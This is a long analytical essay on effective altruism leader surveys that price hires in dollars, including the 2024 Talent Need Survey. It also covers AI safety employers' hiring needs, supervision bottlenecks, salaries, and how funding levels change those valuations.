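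Research on survey methods gives Behar some support. *Understanding hypothetical bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018) found that people exaggerate less when they believe their answers will have consequences. Warning them about the tendency to exaggerate, or asking afterwards how certain they are, also reduces exaggeration. Another advantage of his questions about pay is that others could check the answers against real salaries.

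But his claim that nobody needs the price goes too far. Someone choosing between working for an institute and donating $100,000 a year to it can't decide from the salary on offer or from learning that the institute finds her "transformative". She would get the best help from a director who knows her, who else has applied and what the institute would do with the money, since an anonymous survey about typical hires covers none of these.

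## The 2024 survey: first choice against runner-up, against an empty post, and against a new recruit

The published surveys of the movement's leaders stopped including dollar values for hires after 2018. At the 2019 Leaders Forum, 33 people answered questions closer to the ones Jon Behar wanted, rating from one to five how much a lack of money and a lack of suitable people held back their organisations. The ratings had hardly changed since 2018. The other obstacles leaders mentioned most were a shortage of managers and limited capacity to train newcomers.

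In 2020, leaders' median estimate was that the movement should give away 3% of its capital each year, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021). The main findings of Rethink Priorities' *2022 Effective Animal Advocacy Forum Survey* are about how animal charities should divide their resources among regions, species and campaign targets. In 2023, 41 of the 45 people invited to the Meta Coordination Forum (formerly the Leaders Forum) gave their views on causes, AI safety and the lessons of the past year. Those published results don't include a monetary value for a hire either.

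The closest thing to a new dollar figure is Ben Todd's own estimate in 80,000 Hours' 2021 article. He thought a new donor would typically have to give more than $3 million a year, and often more than $10 million, to be as valuable to the movement as a new person well suited to a leading role, such as running a large project or evaluating grants. For supporting roles, such as research assistants and operations specialists, his range was $400,000 to $4 million a year. The 2018 medians came to $1 million a year for a senior hire and $150,000 for a junior one.

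Todd called all the figures in the article extremely rough, and he wrote it when he believed the movement's money had outgrown its supply of people. Elsewhere in it, he valued an average active member's labour at only $50,000 to $500,000 a year, or $1 million to $10 million over the 20 years he assumed were left in a career.

### Three questions in half an hour

The 2024 survey used dollar values again, after the Centre for Effective Altruism asked Rethink Priorities for questions that would produce specific estimates. Twenty-five people at that year's Meta Coordination Forum took the survey. David Moss and Willem Sleegers (2025) reported the results in *Meta Coordination Forum (2024) / Talent Need Survey*.

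Respondents had 30 minutes for the whole survey, in which they also rated skills, divided resources among causes, compared audiences for outreach and chose how fast the movement should grow. The organisers had chosen attendees with decisions about branding and funding particularly in mind, and many ran organisations that build the movement or raise money for it. The answers are therefore even weaker evidence about the value of an AI safety researcher than the 2018 removal values were.

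Rethink Priorities and the Centre for Effective Altruism also emailed a shorter version of the survey to about 100 other organisations, though many of the emails probably went to junk folders. Seven people replied, and five of them put prices on hires. Rethink Priorities saw no sign that these prices were lower than the main sample's, even though the forum may have drawn mostly on well-funded employers. But five answers were unlikely to reveal such a difference, because even within the main sample the answers to each question typically differed by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

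Respondents first imagined a typical hiring round at their own organisation, once for a junior post and once for a senior one. They stated the runner-up gap, the amount of compensation that would make them "indifferent about hiring your second most preferred applicant, rather than your most preferred applicant". They then stated the vacancy value, the amount that would make them "indifferent about that role not being filled".

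For the recruit value, respondents imagined a person with the same potential lifetime impact as a typical hire. They estimated how much money the whole community would have to receive, for instance as an addition to a major funder's capital, to benefit as much as it would from gaining that person.

| Mean price | Junior | Senior |
|---|---|---|
| Runner-up gap | $88,737 | $455,278 |
| Vacancy value | $272,222 | $1,450,000 |
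| Recruit value | $2,037,500 | $7,308,333 |

The first two questions are more useful to an applicant than the old one because they ask about a choice the employer makes during the hiring round, before anyone has proved themselves. They also specify what happens if the first choice is unavailable.

On the first two questions, the mean price for a senior hire is about five times that for a junior one. Rethink Priorities observed that senior staff at many of these organisations probably don't earn four or five times as much as junior staff. The gap could exist even if senior staff aren't underpaid. If a junior employee produces $100,000 worth of good and costs $70,000, and a senior one produces $290,000 and costs $140,000, the senior employee costs twice as much but adds five times as much after costs ($150,000 against $30,000). The ratio for recruits is only 3.6, perhaps because junior recruits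 eventually become senior.

### How much a second choice is worth

The mean runner-up gap is 33% of the mean vacancy value for a junior post and 31% for a senior one, so hiring the second choice makes up for about two-thirds of what the employer would lose by hiring nobody. The typical respondent seems to have rated the second choice even higher. Rethink Priorities reports a median ratio of 5 for junior posts and 4 for senior ones, apparently of each respondent's vacancy value to their runner-up gap. At those ratios, the second choice makes up for 80% of the loss for a junior post and 75% for a senior one.

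An applicant who measured her contribution against an empty post, rather than against the runner-up, could therefore overstate it by a factor of three to five. The error would be smaller if the runner-up did good work elsewhere.

The difference between the two prices is the value of hiring the runner-up instead of nobody. It averaged $189,667 for junior posts and $994,722 for senior ones. The median for junior posts was $95,000, about half the mean, so a few high answers raised the mean considerably. Rethink Priorities noted that $95,000 may be close to an organisation's cost of making a hire, including managers' time and other expenses, and suggested that hiring the second choice might often not be worthwhile.

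That follows only if respondents forgot to subtract those costs. A runner-up worth $95,000 after costs is worth $95,000 more than an empty post. If respondents did forget, they overstated the value of filling the post, but not the difference between their first choice and the runner-up, because both candidates have the same costs.

Neither question specifies a time period, so the dollar figures are hard to use. The mean junior gap is about $89,000 a year if respondents were thinking of one year, and about $30,000 a year if they were thinking of three. An applicant who could instead donate $50,000 a year to the same employer should take the job in the first case and donate in the second, assuming the runner-up would otherwise do nothing useful. Vasco Grilo, a commenter on Moss and Sleegers' post, advised people in this position to ask the recruiter directly, since roles and organisations vary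 so much.

The missing period also complicates the comparison between the runner-up and the empty post. An employer that turns down its second choice can advertise again in six months, but if it hires him, he may stay for three years. In the invented example of Mara, employing the runner-up for three years would cost the institute $180,000. Waiting six months, at $220,000 a year, and then finding someone as good as Mara would cost $110,000 plus the expense of another search, so the empty post could easily be the better choice. Most of the 2024 respondents probably had a longer vacancy in mind, because they typically put the cost of an empty post well above the cost of hiring the runner-up instead of their first choice.

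### Why this was not a fall in prices

In 2018, the mean removal value was $1.05 million for a junior hire and $7.4 million for a senior one. In 2024, the value of the first choice over the runner-up was only 8% of the 2018 figure for junior hires and 6% for senior ones, and the value over an empty post was 26% and 20%. Someone who saw only the headline figures could conclude that leaders had come to value their staff much less.

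Rethink Priorities cautioned against this comparison because the older figures were for losing an existing employee for three years, with no allowance for a replacement. Those differences can make the values appear to collapse even if attitudes haven't changed. For example, Mara's director valued her advantage over the runner-up at only 17% of the loss from removing her.

The unstated period could account for much of the remaining difference. If respondents in 2024 were valuing a post left empty for one year, the three-year values would be about $817,000 for a junior hire and $4.35 million for a senior one. That would close more than two-thirds of the gap with the 2018 mean for junior hires and about half of it for senior ones. The two surveys also drew on different mixes of organisations. For both reasons, comparing these averages can't show whether leaders came to value their hires less.

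Rethink Priorities pointed out that the values for a new recruit look much more like the old prices. This doesn't show that opinions had stayed the same, because the new prices cover a lifetime instead of three years. Rethink Priorities also noted that the lifetime figure need not be much higher, since people may leave the community or lose their jobs, and respondents may discount what happens far in the future.

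The closest match from 2018 is the question about what Open Philanthropy should pay for five different people. The mean answers ranged from $1.6 million for a biosecurity policy researcher to $11.83 million for an AI security staffer in the US government. Both 2024 means fall within that range, but the range is so wide that almost any plausible answer would.

### How many jobs fit into a career?

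Grilo thought the 2024 answers contradicted one another. If a recruit's lifetime value is the sum of what she adds in each job, and she adds one runner-up gap each time, then

number of jobs = recruit value ÷ runner-up gap

He calculated that a junior recruit would need to hold 40 jobs and a senior recruit 16. If a junior job lasts three years and a senior one ten, the careers would last 121 and 161 years, which he considered unreasonably long.

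For his junior result, Grilo used a mean runner-up gap of $50,737, quoted from the summary of results. The report now gives $88,737, and the other published figures support the change. The figures are consistent if 19 people priced the junior runner-up gap and 18 of them also priced the junior vacancy. The 18 vacancy values would total $4.9 million. Subtracting the average difference of $189,667 per person leaves $1,486,000 for the same 18 people's runner-up gaps. Nineteen answers averaging $88,737 total $1,686,000, so the nineteenth person would have answered exactly $200,000. With a mean of $50,737, all 19 answers would total only $964,000, less than the total for 18 of them.

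With the corrected figure, Grilo's test gives 23 junior jobs, or 69 years of work. The senior result is still 16 jobs, or 161 years, so the correction weakens his objection but doesn't remove it.

Moss replied that Rethink Priorities had compared the recruit value with the vacancy value instead, and that the ratio was only about 5 for both junior and senior hires. His figure is the median of the respondents' individual ratios. Dividing the means gives 7.5 junior jobs, which would take 22 years on Grilo's assumptions, or 5 senior jobs, which would take 50. Moss added that people may achieve more after their first job, or do good outside their jobs. Grilo answered that, except in a few senior roles, the usual alternative to a hire is a less qualified candidate rather than an empty post. He inferred that respondents overestimated the value of more talent relative to more money.

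The two comparisons assume different things about what the runner-up does next, as in Gordon-Brown's example of candidates A and B. Grilo's is right if the runner-up does nothing useful, and Moss's is right if the runner-up does equally good work elsewhere without displacing anybody. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the expected value of hiring the first choice is the average of the runner-up gap and the vacancy value.

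| Probability that the runner-up does equally good work elsewhere | Junior jobs needed | Senior jobs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23 | 16 |
| 50% | 11 | 8 |
| 100% | 7.5 | 5 |

Moss's comparison is fairer for senior posts, which employers often leave empty because they can't find a good candidate, but it overstates the value of junior hires. Open Philanthropy alone turned away dozens of strong applicants in 2018, and some applicants rejected in such rounds leave the field. The fair figure for a junior recruit is probably between 7.5 and 23 jobs.

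But few people spend their whole career in junior posts. At the mean vacancy values, two junior jobs and one senior job are worth $1,994,000 in total, almost the same as the mean price of a junior recruit. At the mean runner-up gaps, a recruit would need two junior jobs and about four senior ones to reach that price, which would take 46 years. A career that long is possible, so the junior answers can be consistent even under Grilo's assumption.

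Promotion explains less of the price of a senior recruit, who already holds a senior job. The unstated period matters more here. No recruit could fill sixteen jobs of ten years each, but if a respondent priced the runner-up gap for the first year only, the recruit would need just 16 years of work to reach the same total. The recipient of the money also matters. The employer receives the compensation for a lost first choice, while the community receives it for a missing recruit, so a respondent who thinks her own organisation would use money twice as well as a large funder should name twice as many dollars for the recruit. That would double the apparent number of jobs.

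Grilo may still be right that leaders overvalue recruits relative to money, but his test would determine whether they do only if respondents had said how long a period their valuations covered.

### Haste, confusion and flattering answers

In the comments on *Meta Coordination Forum (2024) / Talent Need Survey*, Jessica McCurdy wrote that she and many other respondents had found the survey very hard, and that it felt rushed for such difficult questions. She still thought the results pointed in roughly the right direction. Patrick Gruban, another respondent, had also felt rushed and underprepared. He was especially cautious about the prices because he had seen little discussion of how to estimate them and found it hard to come up with such numbers in minutes. He would have preferred to leave them to working groups.

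Moss liked that idea but thought it would be costly. A group could study the questions at length and present its findings to the forum, whose members would then give their own answers. He thought the difficulty came mostly from the subject rather than the wording. He also suggested asking for simpler judgements, such as whether a cause should get more or less money, though these would not always help decision-makers.

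Moss also doubted that confusion was the main reason for the high prices. Surveyors had asked about the value of hires in several ways over the years and kept getting very high answers. If those answers were misleading, he guessed that social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression, was more to blame than confusion.

He is right that a persistent bias needs a persistent cause, but confusion can be that cause. Careless guesses can raise a mean even when as many people guess too low as too high. Some of the very wide spread in the 2024 answers must reflect real differences between organisations, but if even a modest part of it came from guesswork, the means are too high.

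Social desirability bias could also explain some of the answers better than others. The typical respondent implied that the second choice would provide at least three-quarters of the benefit of the first, whereas a leader who wanted to show off her staff would presumably have claimed that nobody else came close. Respondents were probably more tempted to exaggerate the value of a new recruit, because many of them ran organisations whose purpose is to bring people into the movement, and a high value for recruits is a reason to fund those organisations.

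One commenter, calebp, said he would have trusted the numbers more if the survey had asked the same thing in several ways and checked whether the answers agreed. Moss replied that people already found it too long. However, another of its questions makes a rough check possible. Respondents compared 1,000 new, highly engaged members with a number of people who merely learned about effective altruism from something like a long magazine article and never became highly engaged themselves. The median respondent thought that a million such readers would be as valuable as the 1,000 members, which makes one member worth 1,000 readers. (Rethink Priorities gives the ratio as 10,000, which doesn't match its own median.)

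If a highly engaged member is worth as much as a typical junior recruit, each reader is worth about $2,000, or about $200 at the higher ratio. An article with 50,000 readers would be worth $100 million or $10 million, even if it produced no committed members. It is hard to imagine a funder paying either sum. The average engaged member may well be worth much less than a recruit, but the difference would have to be perhaps a hundredfold for these values to seem ordinary. More probably, at least one of the two answers is far from what respondents would give after a day's thought.

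### Does a 10% chance of a recruit justify $200,000?

Rethink Priorities thought the survey's values for new recruits implied that movement-building was enormously valuable. A project that each year brought in at least one typical junior employee who would not otherwise have joined would seem to warrant a budget of $2 million a year. Even a 10% chance of one such recruit might seem to justify $200,000. In a footnote, it conceded that this doesn't necessarily follow, because a funder might adjust for risk or for what the project's resources could otherwise achieve.

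The arithmetic is correct, since 10% of $2,037,500 is $203,750. But the recruit value is the sum at which the funder would be equally well off with the recruit or the money, so $203,750 is the most it should pay for a 10% chance of a recruit. At that price, it has no reason to prefer this project to any other. If it could instead support work that did twice as much good per dollar as money left in the fund, it should pay no more than about $100,000.

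If people are as valuable as the respondents believed, the project's cost should also include the value its own staff would have produced elsewhere. Suppose the $200,000 budget pays for one junior employee, that hiring them leaves a post at another employer empty, and that the mean vacancy value covers three years. The other employer then loses about $91,000 a year on top of the salary it saves. That brings the project's total cost to $291,000 a year, and it needs a 14% chance of producing a recruit to break even.

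The largest uncertainty is what happens to the people a recruit displaces. Suppose she holds two junior jobs and one senior one over her career. If everyone she displaces finds equally good work, she adds about $2 million by the respondents' valuations. If they leave the field instead, she adds only the difference in value between her and the runner-up for each job, about $633,000 in total. A 10% chance of recruiting her is therefore worth about $200,000 in the first case and $63,000 in the second. The higher figure is much easier to justify for a project that finds people able to fill posts that would otherwise stay empty than for one that adds to a long queue of able graduates.

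A funder must also decide how much credit a recruiting project deserves for each recruit. A student may read a career guide, join a university group and attend a conference before she applies for a job, and all three projects may count her as a recruit. If each received $2 million for her, funders would pay $6 million for someone they valued at $2 million. Some recruits would have joined a year or two later anyway, so the project added only the work they did in that time.

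It is also hard to tell whether the chance is really 10%. A project with a 10% chance of finding a recruit each year has a 59% chance of finding nobody in its first five years, after spending $1 million. If the true annual chance were only 2%, the probability of finding nobody would be 90%. After five years without a recruit, the funder would therefore have little evidence about which of the two projects it had been paying for.

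## AI safety employers since 2023: surveys and interviews on whom they need

The 2024 price survey provides little information about AI safety employers, but they have taken part in at least five other surveys or rounds of interviews since 2023. Researchers asked them whom they needed and why hiring was hard. They did not publish figures for how much money the employers would trade for a hire.

### Whom employers want

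Justen, Base and Li of the Centre for Effective Altruism surveyed AI safety experts for the 2023 Meta Coordination Forum. They wrote to 54 people at organisations such as OpenAI, DeepMind and Redwood Research, and 19 replied. Respondents said whether they wanted more or less outreach to each of several professional groups. Information security experts ranked first, followed by academics in machine learning or computer science and promising doctoral students in machine learning. Justen and colleagues cautioned that people had answered quickly and that the sample reflected whom the Centre's experienced staff knew. They had also told respondents to consider how hard each group was to reach, so the ranking doesn't measure scarcity alone.

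The next study, *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), came from MATS, a programme that pairs aspiring AI safety researchers with experienced mentors. In it, yams, Jones and colleagues reported on 31 anonymous interviews, each lasting 30 minutes to two hours, with senior researchers, leaders, funders and policy experts. They sorted researchers into "Connectors", who open up new lines of research, "Iterators", who run experiments within existing ones, and "Amplifiers", who manage people and projects. Safety teams at the large AI companies mostly wanted Iterators, as did organisations with fewer than ten staff, while organisations with ten to thirty staff wanted Amplifiers most. Few employers wanted more Connectors, but Connectors often found organisations of their own, and one commenter compared asking existing organisations about them to asking a company how many chief executives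 it wants.

In 2025, 38 people who ran leading AI safety organisations answered a survey by 80,000 Hours. *Survey results* lists the people these leaders found hardest to hire: good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who knew the field. Several respondents thought that one to three years of relevant experience plus a short course or fellowship could be enough for roles outside technical research. The summary is a newsletter for job seekers and doesn't include the number of respondents who gave each answer.

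*We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports on interviews by staff at BlueDot, which runs introductory courses on AI safety, with more than ten hiring managers in research, policy and communications. The managers' main difficulty was finding people who cared about AI risk and could lead work without much help, a less encouraging result for beginners.

John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and published his conclusions in 2026. He described them as a synthesis of impressions rather than a quantitative study. Technical organisations told him they lacked senior people to supervise juniors. Governance organisations, which fewer of the interviews covered, wanted people who knew AI policy and had worked in government.

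MATS, BlueDot and 80,000 Hours all exist partly to supply the people these employers want, which gives them a reason to emphasise shortages. MATS trains many juniors itself, so Teichman's finding that there are more able juniors than employers can absorb goes against this incentive and deserves extra weight.

### What a ranking leaves out

In the comments on the 2024 MATS report, a co-author estimated that a manager is worth 2.5 to 5 employees, reasoning that each manager makes room for five to ten more staff and is responsible for about half of those staff's output. This is the closest thing to an exchange rate in these studies. In the 2024 price survey, the mean vacancy value for a senior post was 5.3 times that for a junior one, just above this range.

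Halving the team's output would be the wrong way to calculate a vacancy value, though it is a reasonable way to share credit. If the employer could not have hired any of those people without the manager, leaving her post empty would mean losing everything they would have added. On the same estimate, the manager would be worth five to ten employees, plus her own work.

*Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* gives the only explicit dollar value for an AI safety researcher from these years, a median of $125,000, but its respondents were blog readers rather than employers. A commenter who helped run MATS estimated that adding one person to a cohort cost about $20,000 to $25,000. Another replied that the last person admitted would be worse than the average graduate whose value the readers had estimated.

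Rankings don't show how much more one kind of hire is worth than another. Information security experts would come first whether they were worth $500,000 and academics $490,000, or academics only $50,000. A high rank also doesn't imply a large difference in value between an employer's preferred candidate and the runner-up. An institute may badly want security experts because nobody suitable has applied, or because it has six excellent applicants and work for all of them. In the second case, it would lose almost nothing if its favourite turned it down.

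Interviews are more helpful than surveys because an employer can explain what happened when a candidate declined. But an employer who says hiring is hard could mean that good candidates are rare, that the pay is too low or that they can't tell who is good. Only the first clearly implies that the person hired is much better than the runner-up.

### Too few supervisors

According to MATS, a senior researcher can mentor only a limited number of juniors before quality suffers, even when there is money to hire more. Employers therefore look for people who need little supervision, usually experienced researchers who can set their own direction. To avoid wasting scarce supervision on the wrong person, they rely most on whether someone they trust has worked with the candidate. Internal limits on headcount held back some larger organisations that had room to grow.

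Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, gave a similar account in January 2026 in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He said that hiring managers had money and a clear need for staff, but found that applicants were not good enough. As an organisation grows, he said, the main question becomes whether a new hire justifies the extra management they need and can soon take on some of the managing.

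A hypothetical example shows how this affects the value of a hire. A team leader has ten hours a week for supervision. Independent juniors need two hours each and others need five, but every junior would add $200,000 a year after salary. If three independent juniors apply, the leader can hire them all and has four hours left, too few for a junior who needs five. If ten independent juniors apply, the leader hires five and turns away five who are just as good.

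Now suppose the institute can hire a second leader, who also has ten hours for supervision and whose own research would add $300,000 a year.

| Independent juniors who apply | Value of one more independent junior | Value of a second leader |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $200,000 | $700,000 |
| 10 | $0 | $1,300,000 |

If three applicants can work independently, the second leader makes room for two juniors who need more help. If ten can, she makes room for five more independent juniors. Senior people are valuable in both cases because supervision is scarce. They are more valuable when many good juniors are applying, but each additional junior is then less valuable.

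The difference in value between a first-choice junior and the runner-up could be anything from zero to the full value of filling the post. It is zero if the runner-up is equally independent, and the full value if the runner-up needs more supervision than the leader can give, because the post then stays empty. None of the studies counted how many juniors could work with so little supervision, so they can't establish which case is typical.

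Given the shortage, the runner-up gap for senior hires should be close to the vacancy value, because employers should seldom have another suitable candidate. In the 2024 price survey, however, the mean runner-up gap was about a third of the mean vacancy value for both senior and junior posts. AI safety employers might have answered differently from the survey's mixed group of respondents, but nobody has published their answers separately.

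Some senior jobs at AI companies don't fit the prediction either. The companies need experienced software engineers to build safety measures into their products, and MATS found that they usually fill these jobs with existing employees. If an outside candidate declines such a job, the runner-up may be a very good engineer who already knows the company's systems.

### Does anyone suitable come second?

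The strongest claims that no runner-up exists come from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. When it offered Jake Mendel a job assessing grants for technical AI safety research, it told him he was the only candidate left. Mendel (2025) argues in *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* that someone who turns down such an offer will probably leave the team with one fewer hire. Most people with the right background are researchers who don't want to leave research.

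Luke Muehlhauser, who described the 2018 hiring round and now leads the funder's AI governance team, made the same claim in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), posted under his forum name, lukeprog. He expected a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Without that person, he wrote, the money would usually "sit in an account for another year".

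Delaying money for a year costs much less than losing it. The median leader in 2018 discounted donations by 16% a year. At that rate, delaying $30 million for a year is as bad as losing $4.1 million. Coefficient Giving's *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, the advertisement for these jobs, gives a lower average of more than $10 million a year per grantmaker. Delaying $10 million for a year would cost about $1.4 million. These sums are still very large compared with a grantmaker's salary, and they omit projects that would never have started without the grantmaker. Mendel recalls a researcher who asked him for $10,000 and, after several conversations, received $1 million for a more ambitious project, which became a company.

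Scott Alexander, who had run the survey of blog readers, doubted that the money had to wait. He told Muehlhauser he could name five organisations that could use another $10 million well. Muehlhauser answered that an organisation might want the money for work that fell below his funder's standard, or might still be waiting for the funder's staff to investigate it. If a few quick grants could have done nearly as much good, the lack of a grantmaker does less harm than the calculation suggests.

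Another commenter, Robi Rahman, asked why the funder didn't make an offer to the runner-up. Muehlhauser replied that it sometimes did, but that hiring rounds often ended with too few people above its bar, and managers' time was too scarce to hire anyone below it. Rahman suggested hiring more managers. Muehlhauser had already said he could take only so many early-career people before he needed more experienced managers, though he often hired generalists straight from university.

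Coefficient Giving had extended its deadline because too few people had applied. According to a rejection email that a commenter later quoted, more than 1,500 people eventually did. The funder's forum announcement had sought ten or more people, so if it hired ten, there were more than 150 applicants for each hire. That number is compatible with Muehlhauser's account if hardly any of the applicants were suitable. But he conceded that the funder judged applicants as well as it could "with limited investment", so it may have rejected some who would have done well.

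Other employers' experiences give mixed evidence on whether good candidates are scarce. *New talent is coming to AI safety what happens next* (2026) draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven leaders or recruiters. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post. One manager routinely found at least 20 people per round who seemed ready for the next stage, though not necessarily to be hired. Another organisation found that candidates with impressive CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background excelled. Candidates described employers who would rather leave a post empty than risk hiring the wrong person.

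Employers still find it hard to judge candidates in advance, as Open Philanthropy did in 2018. MATS found that even a three-month project was often too short to distinguish researchers who could work independently from those who did well under close supervision. A trusted reference can therefore make one of two equally able candidates look much better than the other.

MATS reports in *How many applicants made it to each stage?* that 2,203 people applied for its summer 2026 fellowship, which offers training rather than a permanent job. Mentors ranked 189 of them, of whom 126 received offers and 63 went on a waiting list. There was therefore one acceptable runner-up for every two offers, and perhaps more, since mentors may not have ranked everyone they would have accepted.

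The MATS commenter on *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* added that mentors rarely competed for the same people. If employers' preferences differ as much as mentors' do, someone who comes second at one employer may be the first choice at another.

There may not be enough jobs for this to happen often. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of published evidence on hiring, estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete technical research fellowships in 2026. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post estimated that about 1,400 people worked full-time on AI safety, though a grantmaker there thought this was too low. At the growth rate Kidd cited, about 25% a year, a field of 1,400 would add 350 jobs in a year. Even a field three times as large would add only about 1,050. Some fellows attend several programmes or return to university, and departures free up jobs, but many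 junior candidates will probably still fail to find one.

People chosen by the most selective programmes do much better. Kidd reported that 80% of 446 MATS alumni had found lasting work in AI safety, a figure that includes some who did independent research on grants. The runner-up for a junior post may therefore have excellent or poor prospects, depending on whether they have been through MATS.

### What employers pay, and how fast they grow

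Some AI safety employers now pay far more than the surveyed organisations did in 2018, when senior staff in the United States earned $60,000 to $180,000. The website Effective Altruism lists salaries for the Coefficient Giving jobs, and IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's $445,000 Job Seeks 'Tasteful And Strategic' Talent to Solve AI Problems* describes a safety post at OpenAI. MATS's *Recruiting Lead* advertises the post of the programme's first dedicated recruiter. Kidd gave rough figures for two research nonprofits, FAR.AI and METR.

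| Employer and post | Yearly pay |
|---|---|
| FAR.AI, research scientist (Kidd's estimate) | $100,000–170,000 |
| MATS, recruiter in Berkeley | $120,000–170,000 |
| Coefficient Giving, senior programme associate to senior programme officer | $151,800–319,500 |
| METR, most posts (Kidd's estimate) | above $300,000 |
| OpenAI, safety researcher | $295,000–445,000 |

METR's pay suggests that it will spend a lot to get the people it wants. But high salaries can't quickly increase the number of experienced supervisors. If METR raises its pay and hires a research lead from FAR.AI, FAR.AI will have a vacancy to fill.

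The small organisations BlueDot spoke to couldn't match the salaries at large technology companies, so they looked for people who cared about more than pay. Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the transition to superintelligent AI, had the opposite problem to Coefficient Giving. Its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) reported a strong pool of candidates but warned that Forethought might not have enough money to hire as many of them as it wanted.

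These salaries also increase how much people give up by choosing a nonprofit over an AI company. Kidd recalled that a couple of years earlier, an AI company would have paid a new hire about $370,000. Someone who took a $150,000 nonprofit job over that offer would give up $220,000 a year before tax, part of which she could have donated. If she could do equally useful safety work at the company, the nonprofit job would need other benefits worth more than that donation.

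Some employers have grown much faster than the two or three hires a year typical of 2018. According to Kidd, Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling each year, and FAR.AI and MATS were doubling. Mendel reported that his team had tripled its staff and its grants in a year with no apparent fall in the good done per dollar. Kidd also knew of a manager at Anthropic with 18 direct reports, well above the five to ten in the 2024 estimate. An organisation short of supervisors can still grow if it can find people who need little supervision.

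MATS itself planned to fill more than 40 jobs in a year. It advertised for a recruiter, asking for applications by 8 April 2026 if possible, and the advertisement was still on its website in August. The job required at least three years of recruiting experience but no background in AI safety, so a shortage of AI researchers can't explain why it stayed open.

### AI and the junior researcher

AI systems now do some of the work that employers used to give juniors. Teichman's interviewees at MATS reported that experienced engineers got more out of AI coding tools because they noticed badly designed code, while juniors often accepted it. Organisations expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years, and more people who could choose good research questions and direct AI systems. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) likewise predicted that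 employers would rely more on experienced managers who could check what AI produced.

They were less sure which kind of researcher would benefit. Most of the technical organisations Teichman interviewed expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years. Kidd expected Amplifiers to be most in demand, although employers still most wanted to hire Iterators. He also thought young people had a good chance because many knew the latest tools well. When a reader asked how well the 2024 report had held up, Teichman replied that MATS had not formally checked.

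AI systems also take up supervision time that could go to juniors. If a senior researcher gets more done in two hours of checking an AI system's experiments than in two hours of mentoring, she has less reason to hire a junior, however low his salary. He might still be worth training because he could become a supervisor, but that takes years, and Muehlhauser wrote in May 2026 that many employees of leading AI companies expected AI to take over all AI research and development within a year or two.

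An employer may spend time supervising a junior researcher who then leaves for a better-paid job, taking the experience to another organisation. The first employer might therefore reasonably place a low value on hiring juniors, even if they are worth a great deal to the field.

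## How the figures depend on funding

The price an employer puts on a hire depends on what else it could do with the money, so 80,000 Hours included easy fundraising among its 2019 explanations for the high prices.

### The value of the next dollar

Let V be the good that a hire does after all costs, and m the good that the organisation does with its marginal dollar, the next one it receives. The director is indifferent at the price p where the money would do as much good as the hire. So p × m = V, or

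p = V ÷ m

If the marginal dollar becomes half as useful, the price doubles, although the hire has not changed. (For large sums the price is higher still, because the last dollar of compensation does less good than the first.)

Suppose two institutes each employ a researcher who does 300 units of good over three years, after costs. The first institute is short of money and gets one unit of good from every $1,000, so its director should ask for $300,000 to give up the researcher. The second has already funded its best ideas and needs $10,000 to produce one more unit, so its director should ask for $3 million.

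Suppose an applicant could either do this work or donate $300,000 over the same three years, and that either post would otherwise stay empty. At the second institute, her labour is worth ten times her donation. But giving the $300,000 to the first institute would do as much good as working at either. The $3 million figure is therefore a reason for her not to donate to the second institute, but it isn't a reason to stop earning to give.

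If the second director can also give surplus money to the first institute, every $1,000 again buys one unit of good and her price falls to $300,000. If a fifth of the value is lost in the transfer, perhaps because choosing a recipient takes time, her price is $375,000. So m should be the good done by the best available use of a dollar, including giving it away or saving it for a year with less funding.

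80,000 Hours thought respondents should in theory have allowed for this, but doubted that they had, because the question offered the money to their own organisation. Some leaders do think about passing money on. In 2024, one respondent reported needing an especially large amount of funding to make grants to other groups, and Rethink Priorities left that answer out of its total to avoid counting the money twice.

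If an extra dollar becomes half as useful to an employer, the payment it would need to give up an employee can more than double, because the salary it saves also becomes less useful. Suppose an institute pays an employee $300,000 over three years, and its director would want another $300,000 to give her up. Her work is worth $600,000 to the institute. If an extra dollar becomes half as useful, it takes $1.2 million to match the value of her work. The institute still saves only $300,000 in salary, so the director should ask for $900,000, three times as much as before.

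The ratio of an employer's price for a senior hire to its price for a junior one depends little on funding, because dividing the two cancels m, apart from the effect of salaries. Employers in all three surveys thought a senior hire was worth several junior ones, and this is therefore better evidence about the people hired than any of the dollar figures.

### How fast does money lose its usefulness?

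In 2017, 80,000 Hours asked people at the Leaders Forum to imagine that a well-informed donor won a lottery and had to give away all the winnings. Respondents guessed how many times more good the donor would do with $1 billion than with $100 million. The median of 20 answers was 4.5 and the mean was 5.1.

By the median answer, the extra $900 million does 3.5 times as much good as the first $100 million, so its average dollar is 39% as useful as the average dollar of the first $100 million. If usefulness falls by the same percentage each time the money doubles, the marginal dollar after $1 billion is 45% as useful as the one after $100 million. A hire who does the same amount of good would then be worth 2.2 times as many dollars when funding is ten times as large.

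A single organisation runs out of good uses for money sooner than the whole movement, which can start new projects. In 2017, the median leader thought that doubling their organisation's funding would let it do 28% more good. On the same assumption about how the usefulness of money falls as funding grows, doubling the funding would make the marginal dollar 36% less useful and raise the dollar value of a hire by 56%.

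The 2024 survey has a more direct measure. Rethink Priorities asked respondents to imagine a very large new funder offering a one-year grant that would fund their organisation up to the point where its marginal spending was less than half as cost-effective as it was at the time. The median organisation wanted $5 million and the mean was $7.84 million. The total was $86.25 million, which implies eleven organisations.

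Under the formula, the largest such grant would double an organisation's price for leaving a post empty. An organisation that would want $1.45 million to leave a senior post empty, the mean in 2024, would want $2.9 million after receiving the full grant. For the median organisation, a single $5 million gift would double the apparent value of the same employee.

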